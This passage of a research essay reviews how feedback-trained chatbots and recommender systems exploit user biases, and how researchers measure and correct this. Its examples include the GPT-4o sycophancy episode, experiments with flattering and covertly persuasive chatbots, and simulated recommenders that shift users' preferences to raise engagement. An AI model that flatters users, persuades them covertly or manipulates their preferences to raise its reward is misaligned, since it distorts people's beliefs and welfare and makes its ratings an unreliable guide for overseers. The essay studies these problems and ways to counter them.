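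The ratings probably influenced the result twice, since they were part of the reward and also among the measures in the trial that helped decide the launch. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the model did well on its standard tests, none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. OpenAI released it because of those users' response. The trial acted as an outer loop of the kind described earlier.

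This is the clearest published case of user ratings contributing to harmful behaviour in a widely used chatbot, but it is weaker evidence than an experiment because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish a comparison between models trained with and without the thumbs signal. Other rewards can apparently limit the effect of ratings, since OpenAI says its main reward signal had done so before.

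OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to hold back models that behave badly, even when user trials go well. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. A later rating gives people time to regret following bad advice, but it would not help with those who never discover that it was bad.

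Developers' more recent descriptions are less specific. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, wrote in January 2026 that training now often includes artificial examples based on a written description of how the model should behave. They added that human feedback still plays a central role, but they don't distinguish users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the judgements of paid annotators. The difference matters because a chatbot usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its reply, so it can't target that person's weaknesses.

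### How people rate flattery and bad advice

Researchers don't need to train a model to find out whether ordinary people's ratings reward flattery. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined a dispute in which most people on an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be either sycophantic or not.

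After talking with the sycophantic chatbot, people rated themselves 25% more "in the right" than the comparison group, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI rather than a person made no significant difference.

People nevertheless trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint covered the live conversations and one of the other experiments, and reported that participants in both rated the quality of sycophantic replies about 9% higher. These ratings came from a survey rather than a product's feedback button, and the researchers instructed the chatbot to be sycophantic instead of training it on the ratings. But the average participant preferred the sycophantic replies, so rewarding a learner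 with such ratings would reinforce flattery of people in general, and the learner would not first have to find a vulnerable 2%.

Sharma and colleagues had access to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people gave while using Claude. They used automatic classifiers to look for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs or to let the chatbot make moral judgements or personal decisions for them. Among 1.5 million ordinary conversations, the most common severe risk, seriously distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

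They then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Where harm seemed to have already happened, ratings depended on the kind of harm. Users who had apparently come to believe something false still gave above-average ratings. Those who had apparently sent a message the chatbot wrote, or acted on its moral verdict, gave ratings well below average, and many expressed regret. The ratings therefore reflected harm that users recognised, but not the harm of holding a false belief.

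These data can't show how the same person would have rated a better reply. People who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't, and the classifiers make mistakes. A high rating for a chatbot that drafts a difficult message may reflect a wish for help, and the rating alone isn't enough to tell that wish from an error of judgement.

Sharma and colleagues also tested what happens when a preference model supplies the reward. They wrote 360 prompts that invited harmful dependence, sampled 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and checked which replies a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness would select. Selecting more strongly for high scores from this model did little to change the rate of disempowering replies, so it neither reproduced the bias in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings nor corrected the problem.

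### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Flattery agrees with the user's existing opinion. Changing that opinion is harder, according to a large field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot with the usual features of commercial ones and gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The rest used an unmodified version, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

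Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. If participants had been voting on a payment of $1,500 a month, covert persuasion would have shifted the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The covert effect is close to the 0.027 that Stray and colleagues measured after changing people's feeds for six months.

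One reason is that few conversations gave the chatbot an opening to raise the policy. It did so in only about 3.4% of them, and 40% of the people in the covert group never saw the policy mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. But rarity is only part of the explanation, because Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect on people who did receive the arguments was 0.068, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats offered more openings received more than twice as many arguments, but didn't change their minds more. A passing remark of about 50 words is probably much less persuasive than a full discussion.

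Participants in the covert group found the chatbot slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it later, although they used it just as much during the study. A publicly available preference model gave openly persuasive replies lower scores than covert replies to the same messages. Training on ratings would therefore give a chatbot some incentive to avoid arguing with its users, and a stronger incentive to avoid doing so openly.

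The experiment is good evidence against the fear that a company could quietly change many people's opinions by adding a few lines to a chatbot's instructions. Velez and colleagues caution that a company could also train a model to be more persuasive, which they didn't try, and that participants knew they were in a study. They also didn't reward their chatbot for ratings, so it couldn't learn which users or arguments were most promising.

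They also tested only persuasion against the user's starting view. A chatbot trained on ratings is more likely to push users towards what they already believe, because they resist this less and rate it higher. Cheng and colleagues found that a single conversation of this kind made people more certain they were right. An eight-week experiment with a flattering chatbot could test whether months of agreement would harden people's opinions further.

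## Telling a bias from a preference in the data

A thumbs-up for a flattering reply looks the same in the records as a thumbs-up for a useful one. Often nothing in the data shows whether a user's response came from a bias or a preference. Without such evidence, a learner can't avoid exploiting the bias, and an overseer can't stop it from doing so.

On the subscription page that preselects the annual plan, 58% of buyers end up with that plan. Perhaps 58% want it and nobody keeps a default out of inertia. Or perhaps 40% want it and 30% keep whatever the page preselects. If *d* is the share who keep the default and *p* the share who want the annual plan, the sales figure says only that

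*d* + (1 − *d*)*p* = 0.58

Infinitely many pairs satisfy this, including one in which nobody wants the annual plan and 58% keep the default. Data from a million more buyers on the same page would make the 58% more precise but leave the split as uncertain as before. Statisticians call this an *identification problem*, meaning that no amount of this kind of data would settle the answer.

### Goals and departures from rationality

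The problem goes well beyond defaults, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function, which scores what the person might do in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour. To give the observer every advantage, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

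Even then, every possible reward function fits the evidence, because for any reward function there is a planner that ignores it and produces exactly the observed behaviour. An assistant that has to act on such evidence can therefore go badly wrong. Whatever it does, under some reward function that fits the evidence, its result falls short of the best possible one by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

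Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring the simplest. The main result of the paper is that this doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. By this measure, three absurd explanations are about as simple as any:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner just produces the behaviour.
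- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and the planner picks the action with the lowest.

Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and these three contain almost nothing more. A realistic explanation also has a counterpart of about the same length, in which the person has the opposite preferences and plans as badly as possible.

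The argument assumes that the evidence consists only of behaviour, that nothing restricts the planner in advance, that the programming language is an ordinary one in which "take the highest" and "reverse the sign" are short instructions, and that the realistic explanation is longer than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann offer the last premise as a conjecture. They support it by pointing out that a realistic account of anchoring would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and that people disagree with one another, and sometimes with their own earlier judgement, about which choices are rational. The mirror-image result doesn't depend on this conjecture and is troubling by itself.

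Some replies propose a different measure of simplicity. We could invent a language in which the true explanation is a single character, but only if we already knew the explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting running time as well as length doesn't rule out absurd explanations either. A more interesting reply is that the same argument would also count against using simplicity in physics, where it seems to work well enough. Physicists divide events into laws and starting conditions, and absurd divisions are possible there too. But the laws of physics are very short compared with what they explain, and nobody has found a comparably short account of what people want.

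Another option is to reject the first premise and look at how the person decides. In an example from the paper, Alice calls a bet at poker with a strong hand. She may want money and have worked out from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confident play that he has a better hand. If Alice were a computer program, her code would show whether she had used the cards or Bob's behaviour. With a human, we would need to know what the relevant brain signals represent.

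The most practical reply is that people judge each other's wants and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and infer that people share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which don't come from observation alone. On this view the problem can be solved, but anyone who solves it has to add such assumptions and should state them.

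### Randomising the default

The company can separate inertia from preference by preselecting the annual plan for a random half of its buyers and the monthly plan for the rest. In the example, 58% buy the annual plan when it is preselected and 28% when the monthly plan is. The difference, 30 points, is the share of buyers who keep whichever plan is preselected. The remaining 70% choose for themselves. They make all the annual purchases on the monthly page, so 28/70, or 40%, of them want the annual plan. With 1,000 buyers per page, the margin of error is about 4 points for the share who keep the default and about 3 points for the 40%.

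This calculation relies on several assumptions:

| Assumption | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|
| Chance alone decides which page a buyer sees. | The two groups may want different things from the start. |
| The same kinds of people complete the purchase on both pages. | If the annual default annoys some buyers into leaving, the groups differ by the time they pay. |
| Nobody rejects a plan because the page preselects it. | The 30 points measure those who keep the default minus those who defy it. |
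| The preselection doesn't change what buyers want or believe. | Buyers who take it as good advice count as inert. |
| Buyers who don't keep the default take the plan they want. | The 40% includes the effect of any other bias, such as one from the order of the plans. |
| Buyers who keep the default want the annual plan as often as the others do. | The true share who want it could be anywhere from 28% to 58%. |

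The last assumption matters most, because the choice of default affects only the people who keep it. If most of them want the annual plan, preselecting it gives fewer buyers the wrong plan, and the two sales figures are consistent with this. A third page with nothing preselected would help test the assumption. If everyone chose what they wanted on that page and 40% took the annual plan, the assumption would hold on average. If 50% took it under the same condition, the buyers who usually keep defaults would have to want it 73% of the time.

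The experiment doesn't refute the impossibility result, because it relies on the company's assumption that a preselected box is no reason to want a plan. The figures would be the same if 30% of buyers sincerely wanted whatever the page preselects, perhaps because they would rather not think about the choice.

A bandit rewarded for annual sales produces poor data on the default effect, since it soon shows almost everyone the annual page. An overseer has to reserve a random share of visitors to keep measuring the effect.

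### Users who consume more than they want

For feeds and video sites, the counterpart of the default is the next item. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a user as two decision-makers. "System 1" is impulsive and reacts only to the present item. "System 2" looks ahead and decides whether to visit at all. If an item appeals to system 1, the user moves on to the next one automatically. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to stay. The model depends on four quantities:

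- *v*, the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested;
- *W*, the value of what the user could be doing instead;
- *q*, the chance after each item that system 2 is still interested;
- *m*, the "moreishness" of the content, which is the chance that an item appeals to system 1.

A visit has two phases. System 2 remains interested for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. After that it would like to leave, but system 1 keeps the user there for another *m*/(1 − *m*) items on average, each of which costs *W* in lost time. So

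average length of a visit = 1/(1 − *q*) + *m*/(1 − *m*)

average net value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *mW*/(1 − *m*)

If the net value would be negative, system 2 keeps the user away altogether. With *v* at 3, *W* at 1 and *q* at 0.8, more moreish content has these effects:

| Moreishness | Items per visit | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
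| 0.92 | 0 | 0 (the user stays away) |

Engagement rises steadily as welfare falls, until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that maximises engagement leaves the user with no net benefit. But engagement and welfare can rise together. If the site kept moreishness at 0 and improved its content until visits lasted nine items, the net value would be 18. The records would show nine items per visit both in this case and in the third row of the table, where the net value is 6.

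Their platform is meant to make users happy, not to exploit them, but it goes wrong by treating longer visits as a sign of happiness. Even if users had no system 1, it could fail by choosing content that holds their interest for longer but gives them less, such as a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. Engagement is a good guide to happiness in some cases, for example when no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value per item.

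Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways to find out which situation a platform is in. It could survey a small sample of users to check whether changes that lengthen visits also raise satisfaction. It could count visitors as well as minutes, because longer visits by fewer people suggest moreish content. It could also insert breaks. A break has little effect on users who are still interested, but it allows system 2 to end the visit, so a large drop in viewing suggests that system 1 was controlling the viewing. Autoplay does the reverse by removing breaks. If it increases the viewing of celebrity gossip much more than that of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

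Like the random default, these tests vary something that shouldn't much affect a person's considered wishes. They also need a normative assumption, here that system 2's preferences are the real ones and that system 1's enjoyment doesn't count. Kleinberg and colleagues make this assumption openly, and say that designers can't draw such conclusions from data alone. The work is purely theoretical, and the users in its model never change, so it can't represent a habit that grows with use.

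### Correcting ratings for the crowd

Once designers have a model of a bias, they can try to subtract it. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Bandit with Herding Effects*, do this for *herding*, the tendency to rate an item as earlier users did. They assume that

rating = α × past rating + (1 − α) × the user's true valuation + noise

This is the earlier formula for the pull of a displayed rating, where α is the strength of the pull. Suppose α is 0.5. If a user values a film at 3 stars and others gave it 5, the user rates it 4. If the user values another film at 4 and others gave it 3, the user rates it 3.5. An ordinary bandit ranks the first film higher, but a bandit that is given α can calculate the user's own values from the ratings and rank the second higher.

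The algorithm has to learn α and the user's tastes together. It uses Thompson sampling and recommends the item with the highest true valuation under each draw, regardless of the rating it expects. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the loss that grows as α approaches 1, where ratings reflect almost none of the user's own view. If the uncertainty about α never shrinks enough, the loss keeps growing in proportion to the number of rounds. This is the same identification problem as before, since estimating α requires past ratings to vary in ways that the films' features don't explain.

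In tests based on data from MovieLens, Yelp, Amazon Music and Google Maps, the corrected bandit's loss levelled off, while the loss of bandits that treated ratings as unbiased kept growing. But Xu and colleagues used the real data only to estimate tastes and the strength of herding, then generated new ratings from their own formula. The tests therefore show that the correction works if people herd in the way it assumes, but not whether they do. They also don't show that a rating which moves towards the crowd's is a mistake, since someone unsure about a restaurant may reasonably give weight to the opinions of a thousand other diners.

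Another approach is to stop contaminating the data. Komiyama and Noda's *Deviation-Based Learning* (2021) studies a recommender that learns from whether people follow its advice. Their example is a navigation app that has data on traffic but not on dangerous roads, which local drivers avoid. If the app always recommends a route, drivers soon trust it enough to follow it blindly, and their choices no longer reveal what they know. If it instead tells drivers when two routes look about equally good, they fall back on their own knowledge and the app learns quickly. In one simulation this reduced the total loss to users by 99%. The drivers in the model are fully rational, so their blind trust is not a bias, but it hides their knowledge just as a preselected box hides a user's preferences.

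### Giving less weight to doubtful judgements

The correction for herding needs a formula for one particular bias. Human feedback on language models contains many, and Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, try to deal with them all at once. When developers train a preference model, they usually assume that the chance of a rater preferring reply A to reply B is

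logistic(β × (reward of A − reward of B))

where the logistic function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The constant β represents how rational the rater is. If A is better by 2 points, a rater with β at 1 picks it 88% of the time, and one with β at 0.1 picks it only 55% of the time, so that rater's choice says little about which reply is better.

Developers normally use one β for all comparisons. Horter and colleagues instead use another language model to estimate how likely it is that the chosen reply reflects a cognitive bias, and the higher the estimate, the lower they set β for that comparison. Because the estimate is about the reply the rater chose, a comparison keeps its full weight when the rater avoids a well-known bias.

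A single β can't correct a biased majority. Suppose raters compare the same two answers four times and pick the biased one three times. If all four comparisons share one β, the biased answer gets the higher reward whatever β is. The unbiased answer gets the higher reward only if the β for the comparison it won is more than three times the β for each of the others.

Horter and colleagues tested this on questions designed to trigger biases, with training data in which three out of four comparisons favoured the biased answer. On the larger of their two datasets, the model gave the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time before this training, 1.8% after training with a fixed β, and 67.6% after training with the adjusted β instead.

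The improvement depended on how well the judge recognised each bias. It exceeded 80 percentage points for all 21 types that the judge recognised with more than 85% accuracy, but there was almost no improvement for the four on which the judge did little better than guessing. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to reverse the judge's verdicts where they were systematically wrong. They simulated the human raters by marking the biased answer as preferred. Most of the questions have an answer that careful reasoning would favour, which gives the judge a standard. It would have no such standard for a reply that comforts one user and flatters another. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people say they prefer risks paternalism.

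### Testing a user by intervention

An overseer without a reliable judge may have only a record of what a user chose. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, ask when such a record can reveal a bias. Their simulated user is a bandit learner who chooses among several options by Thompson sampling and sees whether each choice succeeds or fails. A biased user misperceives some of these results. The observer sees the choices but not the results.

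With a *static* bias, the user sees a fixed share of successes as failures and a fixed share of failures as successes. Suppose the user recognises 75% of successes and mistakes 15% of failures for successes. An option that succeeds 60% of the time then seems to succeed 0.75 × 60% + 0.15 × 40% = 51% of the time. This user behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose option succeeds 51% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that no method can distinguish the two users by their choices alone, however long the record.

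*Confirmation bias* is different because it depends on what the user already believes. The more confident the user is in an option, the more likely they are to see its failures as successes, so they can become permanently stuck on a poor option. An observer who can intervene can detect this bias by making the favoured option fail repeatedly, because a biased user will keep choosing it after an unbiased user would have given up.

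In simulations, this test identified the user's type with 95% accuracy after 16 forced failures in a row. A gentler version let users switch whenever they liked and made the option fail only when they chose it. This version took about 27 rounds, but the average unbiased user experienced only 9.6 failures. The test can't detect a static bias in which the user never mistakes a failure for a success, because biased and unbiased users then see every forced failure the same way. Whether choices alone could reveal confirmation bias remains an open question.

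Biechy and colleagues don't propose using the test on customers. They say that 16 consecutive failures would drive people away and that nobody should fabricate outcomes for real users. A person who persists may also be right, for instance if years of good experience outweigh a bad week. The result is more useful for showing that an overseer needs a controlled change to which biased and unbiased people would respond differently. Random defaults and breaks in a feed are milder changes of this kind.

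### The same model can correct or exploit

The subscription bandit's two tallies estimate the same sales figures that reveal the default effect, 58% and 28%. A company that wants to give people the right plan can use these figures to choose the monthly default, provided the people who keep defaults want what the others want, but the bandit uses them to choose the annual default. The other methods can be used to exploit biases just as easily. An estimate of α shows how far an inflated rating would move a user's own rating. A judge that recognises biased choices could select the replies most likely to trigger them, and a test for confirmation bias could find customers who will stay with a bad product.

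*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) illustrates this with a simulated recommender that picks one of 1,000 videos for a user each day. The chance that the user watches to the end depends equally on how well the video fits the user's preferences and how well its tricks, such as cliffhangers, fit the user's weaknesses. Only the fit with preferences benefits the user.

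A recommender that knew both and maximised completed views got users to finish 77% of its videos, but the average score was about −2.4, meaning users would have been better off doing something else. When a recommender always chose the video the user would like best, users finished only 46%, but the average score was about +3. The gap between the scores comes from the recommenders' different objectives. The minus sign means little, because the point at which watching becomes a net loss is an arbitrary setting of the simulation.

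The recommender's initial information affected its behaviour only temporarily. A recommender that started with the user's preferences did less harm at first than one that started with the user's weaknesses, but it got worse as it learned the weaknesses from viewing records, while the other improved. Both came to behave more like the recommender that started with full information. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is safer for a system to learn preferences directly than to learn biases first and deduce preferences from behaviour. Their simulation supports this for the early period, but it also suggests that withholding a model of the bias only delays its exploitation by a learner that is rewarded for views.

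Rewarding the system for satisfying the user's own preferences removes the incentive to exploit the user, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that the system still gains by overriding the user's choices whenever the user is less than fully rational. If it had inferred with certainty that a buyer wanted the monthly plan, the order page that maximized its reward would not offer the annual one.

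## Penalties on induced preference change

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues proposed that, to guard against user tampering, companies estimate how a recommender would change its users' preferences before they release it, and penalise such changes during training. To do this, a company must infer what users want, predict how a new recommender would change it, and decide which changes count as safe.

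### Inferring preferences from choices

The method represents a person's preferences by a list of numbers u, and each item by a list x of the same length. The item's value to that person at that moment is u·x, found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. If each list has two numbers, one for sport and one for politics, a reader with u = (0.8, 0.6) gets a value of 0.8 from a story purely about sport and 0.6 from one purely about politics. Carroll and colleagues call this value "engagement" and use it as the recommender's basic reward.

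A company has records only of each *slate*, the selection of items on the screen, and of the item the user picked. To get from picks to preferences, Carroll and colleagues assume a *choice model*:

chance of picking x ∝ (share of x in the slate) × e^(β × u·x)

A higher constant β means that people more consistently pick what they value most, as in the formula for people who compare chatbot replies.

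The rest of the procedure goes as follows:

1. The company collects slates and choices from users of its earlier recommenders.
2. It trains a neural network that takes a user's history and outputs a probability distribution over what the user wants now. The choice model converts this into a prediction of the next choice, and training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the recorded choices.
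3. To preview a new recommender, the company lets it produce a slate, draws a simulated choice from the prediction, adds both to the history and repeats.
4. It averages many such runs to estimate where users' preferences would end up.

Unlike in Evans and Kasirzadeh's simulated feed, the network learns from data how preferences change, and the researchers have to assume only how preferences lead to choices. Another network infers a user's initial preferences from later choices, and a third predicts how those preferences would have developed under a different recommender. Training with the penalty requires both, because the penalty compares what each user wants with what the same user would otherwise have wanted.

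### Safe shifts and the penalised objective

Carroll and colleagues treat a preference change as suspect if it departs far from a set of *safe shifts*, changes that they trust not to be especially harmful. They don't try to define a bad change. One candidate for a safe shift is no change at all, which keeps the user's initial preferences as the standard. The other is the *natural preference shift*, the way preferences would have changed without the system. Ideally, this would describe how preferences develop in someone who knows about all the available content and has full control over their own tastes. No data exist on such people, so they approximate it with a recommender that shows a random selection of content.

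They measure the distance from a safe shift by the items the user picks. At each step it is

value of the item under present preferences − value of the same item under the safe preferences

and the total distance is the sum over all steps.

This measures how much of the recommender's success depends on the change in preferences, rather than how far the preferences have moved. It is zero if someone's taste moves from one side of an item to an equal distance on the other, however large the move, because the item is worth as much to them as before. It is negative if the item suits the safe preferences better than the present ones. When the worry is that a recommender profits from changing people, how much it benefits from the change is arguably more relevant than the size of the change.

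The penalised objective subtracts both distances from engagement. Let p be the item's value under present preferences, i its value under the initial ones and n its value under the natural ones, and let a and b be the strengths of the two penalties. Each step then contributes

p − a(p − i) − b(p − n) = (1 − a − b)p + ai + bn

If a and b add up to less than 1, dividing by the positive number 1 − a − b doesn't affect which policy is best. The objective becomes

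p + a′i + b′n

where a′ = a/(1 − a − b) and b′ = b/(1 − a − b). Subtracting the two distances is therefore the same as adding a reward for items that the user would also have valued under the initial and natural preferences. Carroll and colleagues set a′ and b′ to 1, which corresponds to penalties of one third each. The algebra also limits how strong the penalties can be. If a and b add up to more than 1, the weight on p is negative, and the recommender gains by showing people things they now dislike.

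Suppose the invented news site has given a reader a strong taste for celebrity stories that they would hardly have developed otherwise. The reader's interest in local news has stayed the same.

| | Present value | Initial value | Natural value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity story | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.47 |
| Local news | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

The celebrity story is the better choice without the penalty. The penalty lowers its score to 0.9 − (0.7 + 0.6)/3 = 0.47, the average of its three values, so local news becomes the better choice.

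### Results with simulated users

Nobody can check an estimate of real people's preferences against the truth, so Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. They represented preferences and items as directions on a circle. An item is worth 1 to a user whose preference points the same way and −1 to one whose preference points the opposite way. Users' preferences began near 130°. Users assumed that future slates would resemble whatever was most common in the present one, and their preferences drifted towards those they expected their feed to satisfy.

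The researchers deliberately gave the recommender an incentive to change users' preferences. Users chose more consistently when their preferences were near 80° or, especially, 270°, and a recommender gets more engagement from consistent users. Under the random recommender, most users' preferences drifted towards 80°. Reinforcement learning without a penalty instead drove them to the opposite side of the circle.

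The table gives each recommender's average total over a user's whole run when the researchers used the simulation's true rules for both training and scoring.

| Recommender | Engagement (present preferences) | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
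| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Unpenalised reinforcement learning got the most engagement, but its users ended up choosing items that had no value under their initial preferences and negative value under their natural ones. The penalty reversed this, and plots show that users' preferences stayed closer to both their initial and natural ones.

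Engagement also fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this slight, but Pinterest and Kuaishou publish gains of a fraction of one percent as successes, and few companies would give up 30% voluntarily. Engagement is only about 8% lower than with the unpenalised myopic recommender, so the penalty would reduce engagement much less for a company whose recommender doesn't yet plan ahead.

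Carroll and colleagues judge each recommender by the sum of its three scores. The penalised recommender was trained to maximise exactly this sum, with equal weights, so its high total shows that the training worked but does not show that its users were better off. The ranking doesn't depend much on the weights, though. Penalised reinforcement learning still beats the unpenalised version if the initial and natural scores each get only a fifth of the weight of engagement.

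The penalised recommender scored higher when judged by its users' initial preferences (6.21) than by their present ones (5.28). The distance from initial preferences was negative, so the penalty acted as a bonus.

The penalised myopic recommender is harder to interpret. It got more engagement than the unpenalised one, even though its reward also included the penalty. Carroll and colleagues describe its behaviour as somewhat arbitrary, because a myopic learner ignores how the current slate will affect later penalties.

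A real company wouldn't know the true rules by which its users' preferences change. Carroll and colleagues therefore also trained recommenders entirely inside the learned user model, which they had fitted to 7,500 histories of ten choices each. They then tested these recommenders on the true simulated users. The recommender trained with the penalty scored 5.48 for engagement, 5.61 by users' initial preferences and 4.43 by their natural ones. The one trained without it scored 6.40, −1.24 and −1.83. The penalty still kept both preference scores positive, and here it reduced engagement by only 14%.

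The learned model was less reliable for evaluating recommenders. It correctly rated the penalised recommenders above the unpenalised ones, but it overestimated the unpenalised ones. It gave the unpenalised recommender trained on the model a natural-preference score of 1.48, when the true score was −1.83. A company using the model to detect problems would have seen a modest positive score instead of a warning. The model also rated the penalised recommender trained on it above the one trained on the true users, when the true ranking was the reverse. An auditor would do better to use a different model from the one used in training.

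The training data were also unusually helpful. Half the histories came from a recommender that showed a random mix 80% of the time, and the other half from one that picked at random among types of slate. The data therefore gave the network many relevant examples for predicting natural shifts. Carroll and colleagues expect real platforms to have varied data too, because platforms have used many recommenders over the years. But if all of those recommenders were optimized for clicks, the records may contain little that resembles a random feed.

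### Path-specific objectives

A penalty counts changes in users' preferences against the recommender. *Path-specific objectives*, which Farquhar and colleagues proposed in their 2022 paper on agent incentives, instead leave such changes out of the score. In the causal diagram for user tampering, one chain of arrows runs from a post through the user's opinions to later clicks. A path-specific objective ignores an action's effects on reward along this chain and counts its effects along the others.

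The designers first choose a variable to protect, which Farquhar and colleagues call *delicate*. It is hard to say what state of a delicate variable would be desirable, and deliberate influence could easily harm it. Political beliefs are their main example. Next the designers choose a default way of acting and estimate how the protected variable would develop under it. The learner then scores each action by the reward it would bring if the protected variable still developed as estimated, regardless of what the learner did.

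Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a program whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the short route, which runs along a river.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward 1, end | Reward 1, end |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, end |
| Barge | Person falls into the river, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

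An ordinary learner pushes the person into the river and takes the short way, for a total of 10. If the person's position is protected, with "stays where they are" as the default, the learner scores every plan as if the person remained on the path. Under that assumption, pushing them doesn't unblock the short way, so the long way scores best.

If the person falls in for some other reason, the river becomes the new starting point, and the program takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by making the program act at random 10% of the time, so it occasionally barged by accident. It then used the clear path, and its average reward rose from 1 to 1.43. With a penalty of 11 for every barge, the average would be 0.9, compared with −1 for the ordinary learner. The program also has no reason to help the person out of the river, because their position doesn't count in its score.

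For a news feed, calculating the score requires the clicks of a reader who has seen a post but holds the opinions of someone who hasn't, a combination that never occurs. Farquhar and colleagues explain that, beyond a single step, no experiment can measure these clicks. They have to come from a simulation or from extra assumptions about how the clicks and opinions fit together.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on the simulated news site built by Krueger and colleagues, where population-based training had made users' interests drift faster. They protected users' interests but not their loyalty, because they considered it fair for a site to win return visits through good service. To select which recommenders to copy, the outer loop scored each one as if users' interests had developed in the default way. They tried three defaults: interests stay as they are, each user type's interest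 in its favourite topic grows slightly at every step, and interests develop as they would under random recommendations.

All three slowed the drift by similar amounts, though random recommendations worked slightly better than the other two. Accuracy hardly fell, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. None of them stopped the drift, because showing people a topic on this site strengthens their interest in it, whatever the recommender's incentives. Even completely random recommendations caused some drift.

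Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require the protected variable to be *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare such a variable to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure in the right places but survives fumbling and even use as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already live among influences that pull in many directions. The small effects in the field experiments fit this suggestion, at least over a few months. Farquhar and colleagues concede, however, that designers can hardly prove a variable is stable, although one example is enough to show that it isn't.

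### Not trying to change people, and trying not to

Unlike a path-specific objective, which only removes a recommender's incentive to change its users' preferences, a penalty gives it an incentive to stop them from changing, or from changing beyond the safe shifts. Suppose a friend gets a reader interested in chess. A recommender scored by the reader's initial preferences scores higher if the interest fades, so it has an incentive to fill the feed with the reader's old topics. Carroll and colleagues say they don't want a system that works to keep people's preferences static, which is one reason they combine three scores instead of using initial preferences alone.

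A path-specific learner would have no such incentive. If its default is that interests stay as they are now, it would accept the interest in chess as a new starting point, as the program in the ice-cream example accepted the empty path. But it would also do nothing about a harmful change it caused by accident, whereas a penalty gives the recommender an incentive to detect and reverse the change. Penalties therefore seem better suited to unstable preferences, and path-specific objectives to stable ones. Neither paper compares the two methods in the same simulation.

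The penalised and path-specific formulas are closer than this contrast suggests. If the penalty for departing from natural preferences has a strength of 1 and the other penalty is zero, present engagement drops out of the score, and the recommender is scored only by natural preferences. The two versions then differ only in which user picks the items. In the penalised version, the changed user picks them, so the recommender can raise its score by steering that user's taste towards what the natural user would have liked. In the path-specific version, the user in the calculation has natural preferences throughout.

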